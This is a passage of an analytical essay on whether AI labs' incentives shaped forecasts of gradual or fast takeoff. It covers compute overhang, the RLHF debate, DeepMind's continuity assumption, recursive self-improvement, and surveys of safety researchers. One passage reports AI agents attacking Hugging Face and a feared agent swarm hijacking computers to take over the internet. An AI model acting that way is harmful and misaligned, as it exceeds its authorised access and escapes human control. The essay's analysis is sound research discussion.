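| Chip performance per dollar, at Epoch AI's rate | 1.49-fold | about 2.2-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips, if it grows as fast as sales | 2.5-fold | about 6-fold |
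| Chip stocks, budgets and everything else behind the trend | 5-fold | 25-fold |

The sixfold case assumes that the labs keep the same share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that they could also take a larger share, since much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top labs. In that sense, an overhang exists even without a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have been using it up by increasing their computing power faster than the total supply grows, which they cannot do indefinitely.

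Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in computing power used for training runs, counted in doublings. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips gives about 5.2, close to the observed growth in computing power. The overhang argument therefore depends mainly on whether investors would keep paying for chips during a halt. They have more reason to do so now than in 2023, because companies also need chips to run the models they already sell, which a ban on larger training runs would still allow.

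More computing power also doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers two simple scenarios after a halt: a lab either catches up to where it would have been or resumes at the old rate, so that a two-year halt delays everything by two years. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between, but complete catch-up is unlikely because each training run teaches developers how to do the next. A very large run would go better if the lab had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

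### The argument outside the labs

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher outside the frontier labs, made the argument in full in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. She thought a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push other research underground or into countries with looser rules, and make a fast takeoff more likely. Most pause proposals would have stopped development of stronger models but not of better chips, which have many other uses. If performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Cheaper computing would also improve existing models by letting them generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work.

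Belrose's figures are for very long pauses. The best-known open letter asked for a six-month pause, during which chips would improve by about 15% at the rate she assumed. She also argued that takeoff would be gradual by default, partly because a neural network's capabilities follow a power law in training compute, so returns diminish fairly sharply. But if returns diminish that way, a sudden 16-fold increase in computing power should also raise capability by much less than 16-fold. Her strongest point is that without feedback from new models, researchers may spend a pause developing theories that fail on them. She thought this had happened before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on.

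Belrose accepted the overhang argument without being paid by a frontier lab, though people inside the labs could still have accepted it for worse reasons. Other outsiders rejected it. Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress in a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. He reported in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that he had found no good examples.

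The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. The war halted progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of rapid progress followed, though the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Optical cables fitted the expected curve better, but their progress had paused because of a technical difficulty that required three simultaneous design changes. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States and found that Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

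The lack of precedents is only moderate evidence, since few technologies have gone through a complete ban followed by a complete repeal. Heninger's explanations for the lack are more informative. Governments rarely lift a ban all at once, and investors and skilled workers leave a field that a government has shut down. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve their products if they lost AI developers as customers, because AI is a large part of the market for the chips it uses. Jet engines, by contrast, improved whether or not anyone was trying to break the speed record, because racing cars were a negligible part of their market. Heninger still considered an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

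*Against argument from overhang risk*, an online essay that also rejected the argument, took the shortage of chips as evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, because chipmakers would keep releasing better products during the pause. The commenter supposed that each of three new generations would be four times better than the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after three years. At the rate Epoch AI has since measured, it would buy only 3.3 times as much.

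### Products, investment and Altman's chip plans

A company that wants to reduce the overhang also has to consider that its products attract investment, which pays for more chips. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described this cycle as a strength of the business. She wrote that more capable models make better products, which generate more demand, use and learning.

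Spending figures fit her description. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, an asset manager's chart of investment by the largest cloud companies, gives $97 billion for 2020 and $159 billion for 2022, a rise of about 28% a year. Investment dips slightly in 2023, then climbs by about 70% a year to $777 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which draws on the companies' financial filings, also finds growth of 70% a year. According to Epoch AI, additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. This timing makes it hard to argue that releasing products only used up chips that would have existed anyway, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the boom, since Nvidia also had a much better chip to sell.

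Defenders of the argument can reply that the boom used up a different reserve, the money that developers could have spent on AI but hadn't. When training is cheap, a government or a rich company can suddenly multiply its spending. This is harder when the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that accelerating chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. So commercial success may have made a late jump in spending less likely by causing the jump early, which also brought powerful AI closer.

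Altman's own plans were harder to reconcile with the footnote. In February 2024, a year after he published it, the press reported that he wanted to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's supply of chips. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported his answer to sceptics: "You can grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why we will fail. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that Altman had given a smaller overhang as a reason to build AGI soon, and that by the same reasoning more chips would make the transition more dangerous.

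Altman cited the overhang as a reason to build AGI soon, but not as a reason against building more chips. One defence is that more chips create no overhang if developers use them as they arrive, because progress would be faster but still continuous, and any dangers could show up along the way. But OpenAI wanted takeoff to be slow as well as continuous, and more chips would speed it up. They would also increase the computing power left unused if developers ever had to stop. Someone whose main worry was an overhang would want chip production to grow slowly.

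OpenAI also wanted more computing power years before the footnote. In a 2026 essay published by OpenAI, the author recalls that around 2017 the company saw how reliably larger training runs gave better results. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed it had no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the outcome. OpenAI therefore didn't need the overhang argument to decide on scaling, though the argument could still be sound. It continued to expand after the 2024 reports, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its own chip for running trained models (Semafor, *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips*, 2026).

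OpenAI has also become more willing to stop. It wrote in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and in its 2026 essay it promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Either step would leave chips unused for training unless chip production also slowed. If OpenAI means the promise, it no longer thinks that the danger of an overhang always outweighs the benefits of a halt. This is easy to accept for short halts, because at fivefold growth a year, a two-week pause like the one in August 2026 delays growth of only about 6%.

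### Christiano's defence of his work at OpenAI

Christiano used a version of the overhang argument to defend his own research. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that Wentworth criticised, before leaving at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) answered critics who said that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable.

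He argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang in people's expectations. They would have underestimated AI systems for longer, then reacted more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He thought that slowing the growth of training runs would have a similar effect, because developers would later scale up faster from a lower level of spending. He wrote that it would be significantly better for the training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He didn't explain why, but a developer spending $1 billion can raise its budget tenfold far more easily than one spending $10 billion. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, a tenfold increase takes a little under two years.

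Christiano also assumed that researchers will do the great majority of effective safety work when they have systems close to being dangerous. He concluded that these effects together "claw back most of the benefits of slowing down". He thus accepted that a delay would still do some good, so his defence also depends on how much the research had accelerated AI. In a footnote added long after publication, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

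Christiano no longer worked for OpenAI when he wrote this, but he was judging his own record, and people can be biased about their past work without a salary at stake. In the discussion that followed, however, he said that the best case against people like him concerned their help in training language models, rather than RLHF, and that one could reasonably see the release of ChatGPT as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He would have had little reason to volunteer either point if he only wanted to protect himself or his former employer.

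### Did human feedback remove a commercial bottleneck?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had replied that if this were true, more people who wanted to build stronger AI would already be working on RLHF.

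Christiano answered that RLHF had made only a modest difference. OpenAI had released two similar versions of GPT-3.5, one trained with RLHF and one on examples of good answers, and in comparisons he had seen, the RLHF version was slightly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy to use, at a time when the public didn't know how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also expected that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have built something equally good without his research. Habryka was unconvinced by this example, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation.

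Habryka and Christiano soon disagreed too about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, took this as a sign that RLHF decided whether a chatbot could be sold. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. But Habryka had identified a gap in Christiano's comparison, which was about the quality of ordinary answers, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst ones.

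Habryka and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect on timelines were closer than the tone of their argument suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that total, an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought that the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on the race.

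Both estimates are guesses, but the release dates allow a rough check. OpenAI released GPT-4 about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, as Christiano believed, ChatGPT's release can't have brought the boom forward by much more than fifteen weeks, which is close to the top of Habryka's range. This limit doesn't apply to RLHF itself. If GPT-4 also needed RLHF to succeed commercially, the boom would have come later without it.

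Habryka worried less about the weeks than about the number of companies in the race. He expected regulation to become much harder with Microsoft and Google both investing heavily. This undermines OpenAI's other reason for hurrying, that coordination is easiest while there are few labs. A commenter replied that large companies might welcome regulation that burdened smaller rivals, and the leading labs have since asked for common rules. But by 2026 those rules would have had to cover many more developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. If the leading labs agreed to pause for longer than that, they could lose their lead unless the developers of open models paused too.

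## What AI companies gain from gradual and from rapid forecasts

A company that could lose its lead by pausing has a reason to favour forecasts that imply nobody needs to pause. This gives some support to the first premise of the charge, that the gradual view suits the labs' business. But the gradual view consists of several claims, and a company needs only some of them. A company can also profit when people believe that AI will soon advance very fast.

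### The benefits of a gradual forecast

The most immediate benefit of a gradual forecast is that a company can sell its products now, which was the practical conclusion of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. That argument requires AI to progress continuously from one release to the next, but it works equally well whether takeoff lasts one year or ten.

Gradual progress also leaves critics without an obvious moment to demand a halt. People who expect a sudden leap can insist that developers stop before it. If progress is gradual, a developer can call each step small, and any stopping point looks arbitrary. Governments often set limits on continuous quantities, such as driving speed, so gradual progress doesn't rule out a halt. But someone has to choose the limit and defend it, and the company can keep building while people argue.

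Legislators who expect small harms to come before large ones may prefer to wait and regulate the harms they have seen. But this requires takeoff to last long enough for them to pass laws. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law could not respond in time to a three-month takeoff, even a perfectly smooth one.

A company also wants its safety research on current models to apply to future ones. If it does, the company can present the results as progress on the main problem, and its safety team can feel that the work matters. If the strongest systems will be fundamentally different from current ones, the results show only that today's products behave well.

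In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the conflict of interest in general terms. Developers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development, so they find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe and need outside review. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies, and warned that nobody can count on an industry to support limits on itself. His list of sceptics' arguments includes the claim that a soft takeoff will leave time to prepare, but he classed it as an argument about priorities, separate from those he called biased. His account implies that the labs would play down the danger and resist regulation. By 2026 the heads of the leading labs were publicly doing the opposite, so the incentives must be more complicated than he supposed.

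### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail which form of gradualism Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. This assumption rules out large jumps relative to those inputs, but doesn't limit how much capabilities could rise in a given year.

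The plan can still work if a model suddenly improves, as long as the model doesn't go from incapable to reliable in a single step, such surprises are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, and each affects a narrow skill rather than everything at once. Under these conditions, developers can test their safety methods as models improve, and prepare only for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale could bring. Like OpenAI, Shah and colleagues expect to learn from what users do with released models.

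Shah and his co-authors acknowledge that the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins must be, and that if it were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be "economically infeasible". A company that believed AI progress was completely unpredictable would have to stop developing it or accept the risk. They don't offer the cost as a reason to think that progress is continuous, but it shows how much their employer depends on that assumption.

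The evidence for gradual takeoff comes partly from the history of technology. When thousands of people try to improve something, they divide the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Large jumps are therefore rare, though historians have found several. Language models' scores on broad tests also improve fairly smoothly. In one study, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. But in another study, predictions were off by up to 20 points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in computing power.

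Results on single tasks are more erratic. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a larger model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy, and found only a few. The two they describe are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to mislead language models. In both cases, the developers had increased computing power about tenfold or more, which is rare between successive models.

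The paper also gives arguments against its own conclusion. Other researchers had attributed many apparent jumps to scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit to a model that is getting closer. Shah and his co-authors point out that people care whether a model can do the task, and that researchers may think of the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. They also warn that outsiders could find a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody has tested for safety. With these concessions, the paper does more than argue the company's case, but its measurements all come from models well below the level at which takeoff would begin.

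Continuity in this sense is compatible with an extremely quick takeoff. Shah and colleagues separately assume that AI systems might automate research and start a runaway feedback loop. They illustrate this with a model from growth economics, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *I* is research effort, and software improves at the rate

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*.

Here *θ* is a constant, *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves, and *λ* measures how much additional effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *c*. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, *I* = *cA*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth accelerates without limit if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if *λ* is smaller.

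The important question is therefore whether the ratio *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Economists have estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which would slow the loop, and growth in the chip supply, which would speed it up. Shah and his co-authors concluded that explosive growth was plausible enough to plan for.

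They accept that automated research could produce a large jump in capability per month. This wouldn't violate their assumption, because automated research is one of the inputs. If AI systems did a decade's worth of research in three months, capability could rise by a decade's worth in that time and still count as continuous. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, since the world economy would have no time for a complete four-year doubling. The plan would then require AI systems to do most of the safety research too, because people couldn't keep up.

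DeepMind's researchers thus defend the part of gradualism that lets the company keep training and testing models. But they don't promise that society will have time to adapt, and they believe developers must prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear, so their paper gives legislators little reason to wait.

### Anthropic's argument from sudden changes

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic defended training frontier models on nearly opposite grounds. It wrote that safety researchers need large models because they differ qualitatively from smaller ones, with differences "including sudden, unpredictable changes". It also wrote that its most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If Anthropic had expected everything about models to change smoothly with size, it would have had less reason to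 insist on the largest, since researchers could have learned much the same from cheaper ones.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard safety would be, so it wanted to spread its research across optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop. Anthropic expected its research to help most in the intermediate scenarios.

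This plan rests on a modest gradualist assumption. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". To raise the alarm in time, a lab needs a period when models are strong enough to reveal the danger but weak enough to control. The company gave no separate argument that such a period would occur or that its researchers would recognise it.

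Anthropic otherwise warned that progress could be fast. It guessed that the computing power in the largest training runs would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and it thought that AI's contribution to AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It said it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected. It then conceded that the whole picture might be wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The bias it suspected was towards expecting too much progress too soon. People who watch models improve every day might well overestimate how long the improvement will last, which would make them more likely to expect a fast takeoff, or at least an early one.

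The admission was brief and didn't mention money. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the document, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He thought any claim to resist those incentives needed a long justification. The best evidence Anthropic offered that it could resist them was its handling of Claude, its chatbot. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably gave up some commercial advantage. But the decision to release followed competitors' progress, and Anthropic could justify it without any view about takeoff.

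### The benefits of a rapid forecast

Investors will fund companies that offer the prospect of a takeoff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a lab pursuing self-improving AI, had raised $650 million, and that Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers with a similar aim, had raised $50 million. An established lab that expects to be the first to automate research can make the same pitch to investors, and it has much larger revenues.

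In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals. They expected AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and believed that by March 2028 these systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They justified the goal on safety grounds, because alignment is a hard research problem and they thought people would need AI's help to solve it quickly enough. Automating research would also make OpenAI's models improve faster, so this is another case where the safety argument supports what the company would want to do anyway for business reasons.

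Rapid forecasts also help with recruitment, particularly when a company has a reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many of the people the company hired had joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the firms they turned down why they did so, and those firms then become more interested in the practice. Recruits have more reason to care about such practices if powerful AI is only a few years away. But Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that new employees may exaggerate how much safety mattered to them because they want to fit in.

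A company whose forecasts people believe also gets the attention of governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello, and wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Quartz called an earlier essay, in which he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a positioning statement as well as a warning. If politicians expect AI like that, they will want advice from the few people who can build it.

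Expecting a fast takeoff is also the best reason to race. If progress is slow, a company or country that falls six months behind stays only six months behind, but if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, the leader could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei has argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. President Trump used similar reasoning against a slowdown when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

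An AI company would not want people to expect too fast a takeoff. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming an addressable market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's current annual output. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, everyone dies before such a market can develop. Investors need AI to transform the economy while people still control it and can collect the profits. Christiano's version of takeoff is close to ideal for selling shares, because it is gradual enough for the company to earn the money and quick enough to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars now.

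### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of the two most successful labs said progress was becoming too fast. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that he expected the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. "I am concerned no one is prepared for the consequences", he wrote. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had shared safety standards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development*, he said no lab had solved alignment well enough to justify going at full speed.

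Pachocki preferred work on alignment and monitoring, combined with coordinated slowdowns when necessary, to a general halt, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026). He thought AI should advance as fast as confidence in safety allows, and that voluntary company policies might eventually become mandatory standards. Within days, OpenAI was also publicising its progress towards recursive self-improvement, which he feared. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its AI agents did three days of work for each day a human researcher did.

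*An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the claim that developers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improvement. When a lab predicts that AI will soon do its research, it is therefore partly announcing a plan. Unlike an outsider who makes the same prediction, the lab can help make it come true or decide to make it false.

Less than a week after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies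 agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for others.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that lab employees always find reasons to expect an easy takeoff. Sceptics answered that fear also benefits the companies. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported the appeals alongside Anthropic's confidential draft filing for a share sale and the $20 billion that Musk's xAI had raised to expand. Alberto reported that reactions to Amodei's essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to saying its plan didn't go nearly far enough, and quoted the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the essay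 an attempt to hold back China.

The sceptics are right that the timing suited Anthropic, but that is weak evidence of whether Amodei believed what he wrote. A company about to sell shares would normally prefer not to announce that its industry's products might soon take over the internet. His remedy is more revealing, because he promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the most demanding steps in his plan depend on other companies and governments. Someone leading the race would probably propose this whether they were sincere or cynical.

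Amodei's account of the past is also convenient. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compared slowing down to study their alignment then to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. This agrees with what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about needing systems near human level. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety lessons pass steadily from each generation of models to the next. If the 2023 models were like bacteria, little of what researchers learned from them would apply to later models. A lab leader in 2029 could also make the same comparison about the models of 2026, and argue again that the useful time to slow down has only just come.

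In November, Amodei asked for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but added that at other times it doesn't.

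Mowshowitz's more important criticism was of Amodei's claim that careful developers can make the risks very small. "He has to take this position", Mowshowitz wrote, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise everyone's standards. Amodei could not remain head of a company that builds AI if he said that careful work would fail to make it safe, though he can say in public that takeoff may be very fast, that his own industry is reckless and that governments should intervene.

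### Which gradualist claims the business needs

AI companies need people to believe that the next model won't become uncontrollable without warning, that today's research will help make it safe, and that if the danger becomes too great, someone will notice in time to stop. If any of these claims is false, training the next model is very hard to defend. The companies don't need people to expect a long takeoff. DeepMind's safety plan allows for an explosion in capability within months, Anthropic predicted a swift transition from the beginning, and OpenAI is trying to automate its own research. They don't need distant timelines either, which would discourage their investors.

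Someone who knew only the labs' commercial interests in 2022 could have predicted that each lab would find a reason to keep training frontier models, and that any slowdown it proposed would usually bind its rivals too, but not whether it would forecast gradual or sudden progress. OpenAI defended its work by saying that progress is continuous, while Anthropic defended similar work by saying that large models change suddenly. The same person would also have had trouble predicting that OpenAI's chief scientist would tell the public that nobody was prepared for what his company was building.

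Incentives alone therefore explain the labs' decisions better than their views on takeoff do. This weakens the usual charge that working at labs biased researchers towards gradual takeoff, because an employee who expects takeoff to last five months is almost as useful to a lab as one who expects it to last five years. The pressure would be strongest on someone who came to think that the next training run could end in disaster without warning, since that person could not easily keep helping with it.

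## Whether researchers were gradualists before they joined

If lab jobs made researchers more gradualist, lab staff should expect a slower or smoother takeoff than similar people elsewhere, and they should have formed that view after they were hired. Surveys can test the first prediction, but most of them asked about something other than takeoff or left out the labs. Dated writings by people who later took lab jobs are better evidence, and they can test the second prediction.

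### Two surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. He wrote to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and representatives passed the questions on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 of about 117 people replied. The median answers were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

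The invitations covered the right groups for comparing lab staff with outsiders, but too few people replied. Nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation, and 17 people gave none. Of the 27 who named an employer, five worked at MIRI and the other 22 worked at OpenAI or one of three other organisations. Bensinger plotted the OpenAI answers in their own colour and left any analysis to his readers. The one OpenAI response he described in words came from a technical safety researcher who answered 25% and 30%, close to the medians for the whole group. He did not give former OpenAI employees a separate colour, though they would have made an interesting comparison.

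Even with more replies, the survey couldn't have settled the matter, because it measured risk, not takeoff speed. The two are related, since people who expect a sudden takeoff usually think it more dangerous. But a researcher can give a low estimate because alignment looks easy, or a high one because of a danger that doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. One respondent, who answered 15% and 50%, was worried that AI might gradually reshape human preferences until people welcomed a world they would once have disliked. Another, who answered 98% and 96%, wrote of "instant death". If OpenAI's staff had given lower estimates than MIRI's, that could have reflected a disagreement about takeoff, alignment or what counts as a drastic loss.

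Bensinger found a sign that opinion had moved. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on the kind of disaster described in his first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 identifiable researchers at those organisations did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, though it also made him doubt his original guess. Some of the 19 worked at MIRI and at university institutes, so the result is weak evidence about labs in particular.

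An earlier survey came closer to the question of takeoff. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two others came from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one, AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people slowly lose their influence over the future. In the other, many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically. The remaining named scenarios were war and deliberate misuse.

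The median respondent gave each named scenario a probability between 10% and 12.5%, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. If that drop reflects the drift away from fast takeoff that critics attribute to the labs, it happened largely among people whom no frontier lab was paying. The organisations that Clarke and his co-authors list among those they contacted are non-profits, funders and academic groups, and do not include OpenAI or DeepMind.

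It may not reflect growing gradualism, however. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Someone who joined the field when people discussed one scenario, and later had to divide 100% among six options, would have lowered the first scenario's probability even without changing their mind about takeoff.

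The labs could also have influenced outsiders. Christiano was at OpenAI when he wrote the essay that supplied two of the alternatives. If a lab had biased a few influential writers whom everyone else read, a survey of outsiders would also show the lab's effect. Whether this happened depends mainly on what Christiano believed before OpenAI hired him.

### How far the comparison group matters

Machine-learning researchers in general doubt a fast takeoff more than most safety researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) continues a series of surveys of people who publish on AI. Respondents rated the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, including progress in AI. In 2016 and both later rounds, the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct. The median chance that AI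 would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level was 10% in all three rounds. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% afterwards.

Compared with these figures, Christiano's view implies a fast takeoff. He expects takeoff to last one to five years, while the typical AI author thinks it quite possible that machines will still not be vastly better than people thirty years after matching them. Lab safety researchers who agree with Christiano are more gradualist than MIRI but much less gradualist than their own profession. If contact with ordinary machine-learning engineers made safety researchers more gradualist, it did not bring them close to the engineers' views.

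Safety researchers seem to have become more gradualist after 2016, while the median AI author's answers hardly changed, so the safety researchers weren't following a shift across the whole field.

Fewer surveys compare industry with academia, and their results differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in beliefs about AI between these professions. But "industry" covers far more than frontier labs, and the published comparison uses measures of AI progress by 2030, which bear more on timelines than on takeoff.

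Field and colleagues did find in their interviews that lab researchers were more inclined than academics to take an intelligence explosion seriously. But two researchers at frontier companies disagreed about how sudden it would be. One said that "singularity" was a good term, even though people mock it, because he couldn't see past the point where someone has built a system that improves itself very quickly. The other complained that people talk about self-improvement as if somebody will get it working one day, when it is already happening, and said "to me, it seems much more gradual". The group was so small that a count of gradualists would depend heavily on who accepted the invitation.

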